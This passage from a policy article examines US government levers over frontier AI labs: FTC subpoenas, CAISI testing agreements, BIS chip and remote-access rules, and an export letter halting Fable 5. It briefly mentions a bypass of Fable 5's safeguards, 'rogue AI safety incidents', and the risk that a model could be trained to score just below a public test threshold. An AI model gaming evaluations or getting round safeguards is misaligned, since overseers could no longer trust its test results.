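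The FTC began investigating leading AI labs in the summer of 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands to each company run to 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

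Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and to Curi, the FTC's focus on the company's executives appears to confirm that warning. The evidence is thin, because the FTC also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies it didn't name and plans to send demands to more organizations.

A lab has much better legal protection against the commission than against an export order. It can ask the commission to narrow or cancel a demand. If the lab still refuses to comply, the commission has to persuade a federal judge to enforce the demand. The commission must also prove its case before it can impose an order on a lab that won't settle, and the lab can then appeal to a federal court.

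In 2012 the FTC required Facebook to have outsiders assess its privacy practices every two years for 20 years, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the order. A similar order could require outside safety assessments at a lab with no federal contract. Facebook's assessments, however, did not stop the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica from obtaining data on tens of millions of users.

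The FTC's power is also better suited to broken promises than to catastrophic risk. If a lab promises to test every model and then skips a test, it may have deceived its customers, but a lab that promises nothing is harder to pursue. The law doesn't fit internal accidents well either. To act on the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the FTC would probably have to rely on what OpenAI had told customers about its safeguards or show that the break-in harmed consumers.

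### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests models before release under agreements with the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI signed up in 2024, and many other leading labs followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The 2024 agreements let the government use major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they didn't require the government to publish the results.

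These agreements are voluntary. CAISI can ask for what a lab has agreed to provide, but it can't force the lab to fix a problem or delay a launch, and a lab can stop taking part. These limits seem minor compared with the benefit of getting early information about dangerous models. The agreements also let the government test consumer products it doesn't intend to buy.

However, CAISI belongs to the same department that stopped Anthropic's sales. When asked at the July hearing whether BIS had analyzed the models itself, Kessler said such assessments were CAISI's job. A lab might reasonably worry that test results it provides voluntarily will become grounds for an export order. It could then give testers less access, leaving the government knowing less than before.

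### Chips and rented computing power

All these powers work best against companies that do business in the United States. The government probably has the most influence over a lab in China through access to advanced chips, because a foreign developer still wants American hardware even if it doesn't need American customers.

American law requires a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for their offices outside China. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). But a Chinese lab could rent the same chips over the internet from a data center in a third country. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap.

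Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already provide such computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule regulates chip sellers and data centers, and it affects Chinese labs when they can't rent enough chips. Because the rule controls the chips themselves, BIS doesn't have to claim that renting computing power is an export.

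The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A lab running 760 of these chips at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it would need a little over seven months to reach the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American frontier laws. The rule is therefore likely to slow very large projects much more than modest ones. It counts data centers that share work over a network as one, but a lab might still rent below the limit at each of several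 unconnected ones.

A license can also come with conditions. For some chip sales, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its customers and an outside laboratory to test each shipment. The applicant must also list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. These conditions cover who uses the chips, not how safely those users train models, but BIS could probably add some security requirements.

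None of this gives the government much power over an American lab, because a company that buys chips from an American seller for a data center in Texas isn't exporting anything. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defense, to make companies report on training runs above 10^26 operations. The order covered labs without federal contracts, but it set no safety standard. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

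Chip controls also come too late for a model whose weights are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The government has few alternatives. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

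### Compared with a statute and a contract

The table compares these powers with a general frontier law, such as the proposed Great American AI Act, and with a safety clause in a federal contract.

| Power | Reach | Content | Openness | Durability | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Any company whose model the Commerce Department treats as controlled | Limits on foreigners' access; other promises through negotiation | Private letter | Less than three weeks for Anthropic | Weak: mainly claims under the Constitution or that officials exceeded their powers |
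| Voluntary framework and CAISI agreements | Labs that agree | Early access for testing | Classified test, unpublished framework | Until a lab leaves or a president ends them | Almost none, but a lab can refuse |
| FTC investigation and order | Most companies | Documents and testimony, then remedies for unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly private until the FTC brings or settles a case | Orders often last 20 years | Strong |
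| Chip and cloud rule | Chip sellers and data centers worldwide, and labs indirectly | Limits on who can use computing power | Published, with comments after it took effect | Until officials change it | As weak as for the letter |
| Frontier statute | Every developer that meets its trigger | Anything the Constitution allows, including audits and internal use | Published | Until Congress changes it | Usually strong |
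| Contract clause | Firms that accept it | Mostly the system the agency receives | Usually published, but bid scoring may not be | Until the contract ends or officials drop the clause | Contract claims and bid protests |

A contract clause has less reach than a statute or an export order because it binds only companies that sign it. But it is more open than an export order and easier to challenge. A lab can read the clause before signing, propose changes or refuse it, whereas Anthropic learned the terms of its export order when the letter arrived.

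Export controls can be more open than the letter was. BIS published the chip rule and will accept comments on it until January 19, 2027. But the same rule removed the Biden administration's category for the weights of some advanced models, so officials will probably need another private letter or a new category if they want to stop another model. Mayer Brown suggests a published category based on technical measures, so that every developer would know what worries the government.

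### Speed, secrecy and fairness

Supporters of discretion can point to how fast the government acted in June. The Commerce Department stopped the sale of Fable 5 three days after its launch, while the General Services Administration took nearly fifteen months to put its AI clause into effect. Officials also lifted the controls quickly once they decided the risk had fallen. A statute with a fixed list of dangerous abilities might not have covered the problem.

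Some secrecy is necessary too. The dispute was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and publishing the details would have helped attackers use it. A public test would also let a lab train its model to score just below the threshold.

The government has good reasons to hide test questions and unpatched flaws, but not the whole procedure. It could, without helping hackers, publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and what a lab can do to change it. Judges can also examine classified evidence in private.

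Without stated criteria, a lab doesn't know what to fix before launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. The public can't check Kessler's account because the government has not released the evaluation.

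It is also hard to tell whether officials treated the labs equally. Anthropic received a binding order after its launch, during its dispute with the Pentagon, while OpenAI received a request before its launch. Anthropic said other models had the same minor weaknesses. If so, a consistent rule should have covered them too. But both companies had to limit a leading model to approved partners for a time, and OpenAI waited at least 12 days to launch its model broadly. Officials may simply have improved their timing. With a published standard, outsiders could compare the two cases and find out.

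Conner's think tank article warns that a president could abuse this power, for example if officials named the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and refused the Democrats, without telling anyone. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the June order would not require officials to disclose it. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the president.
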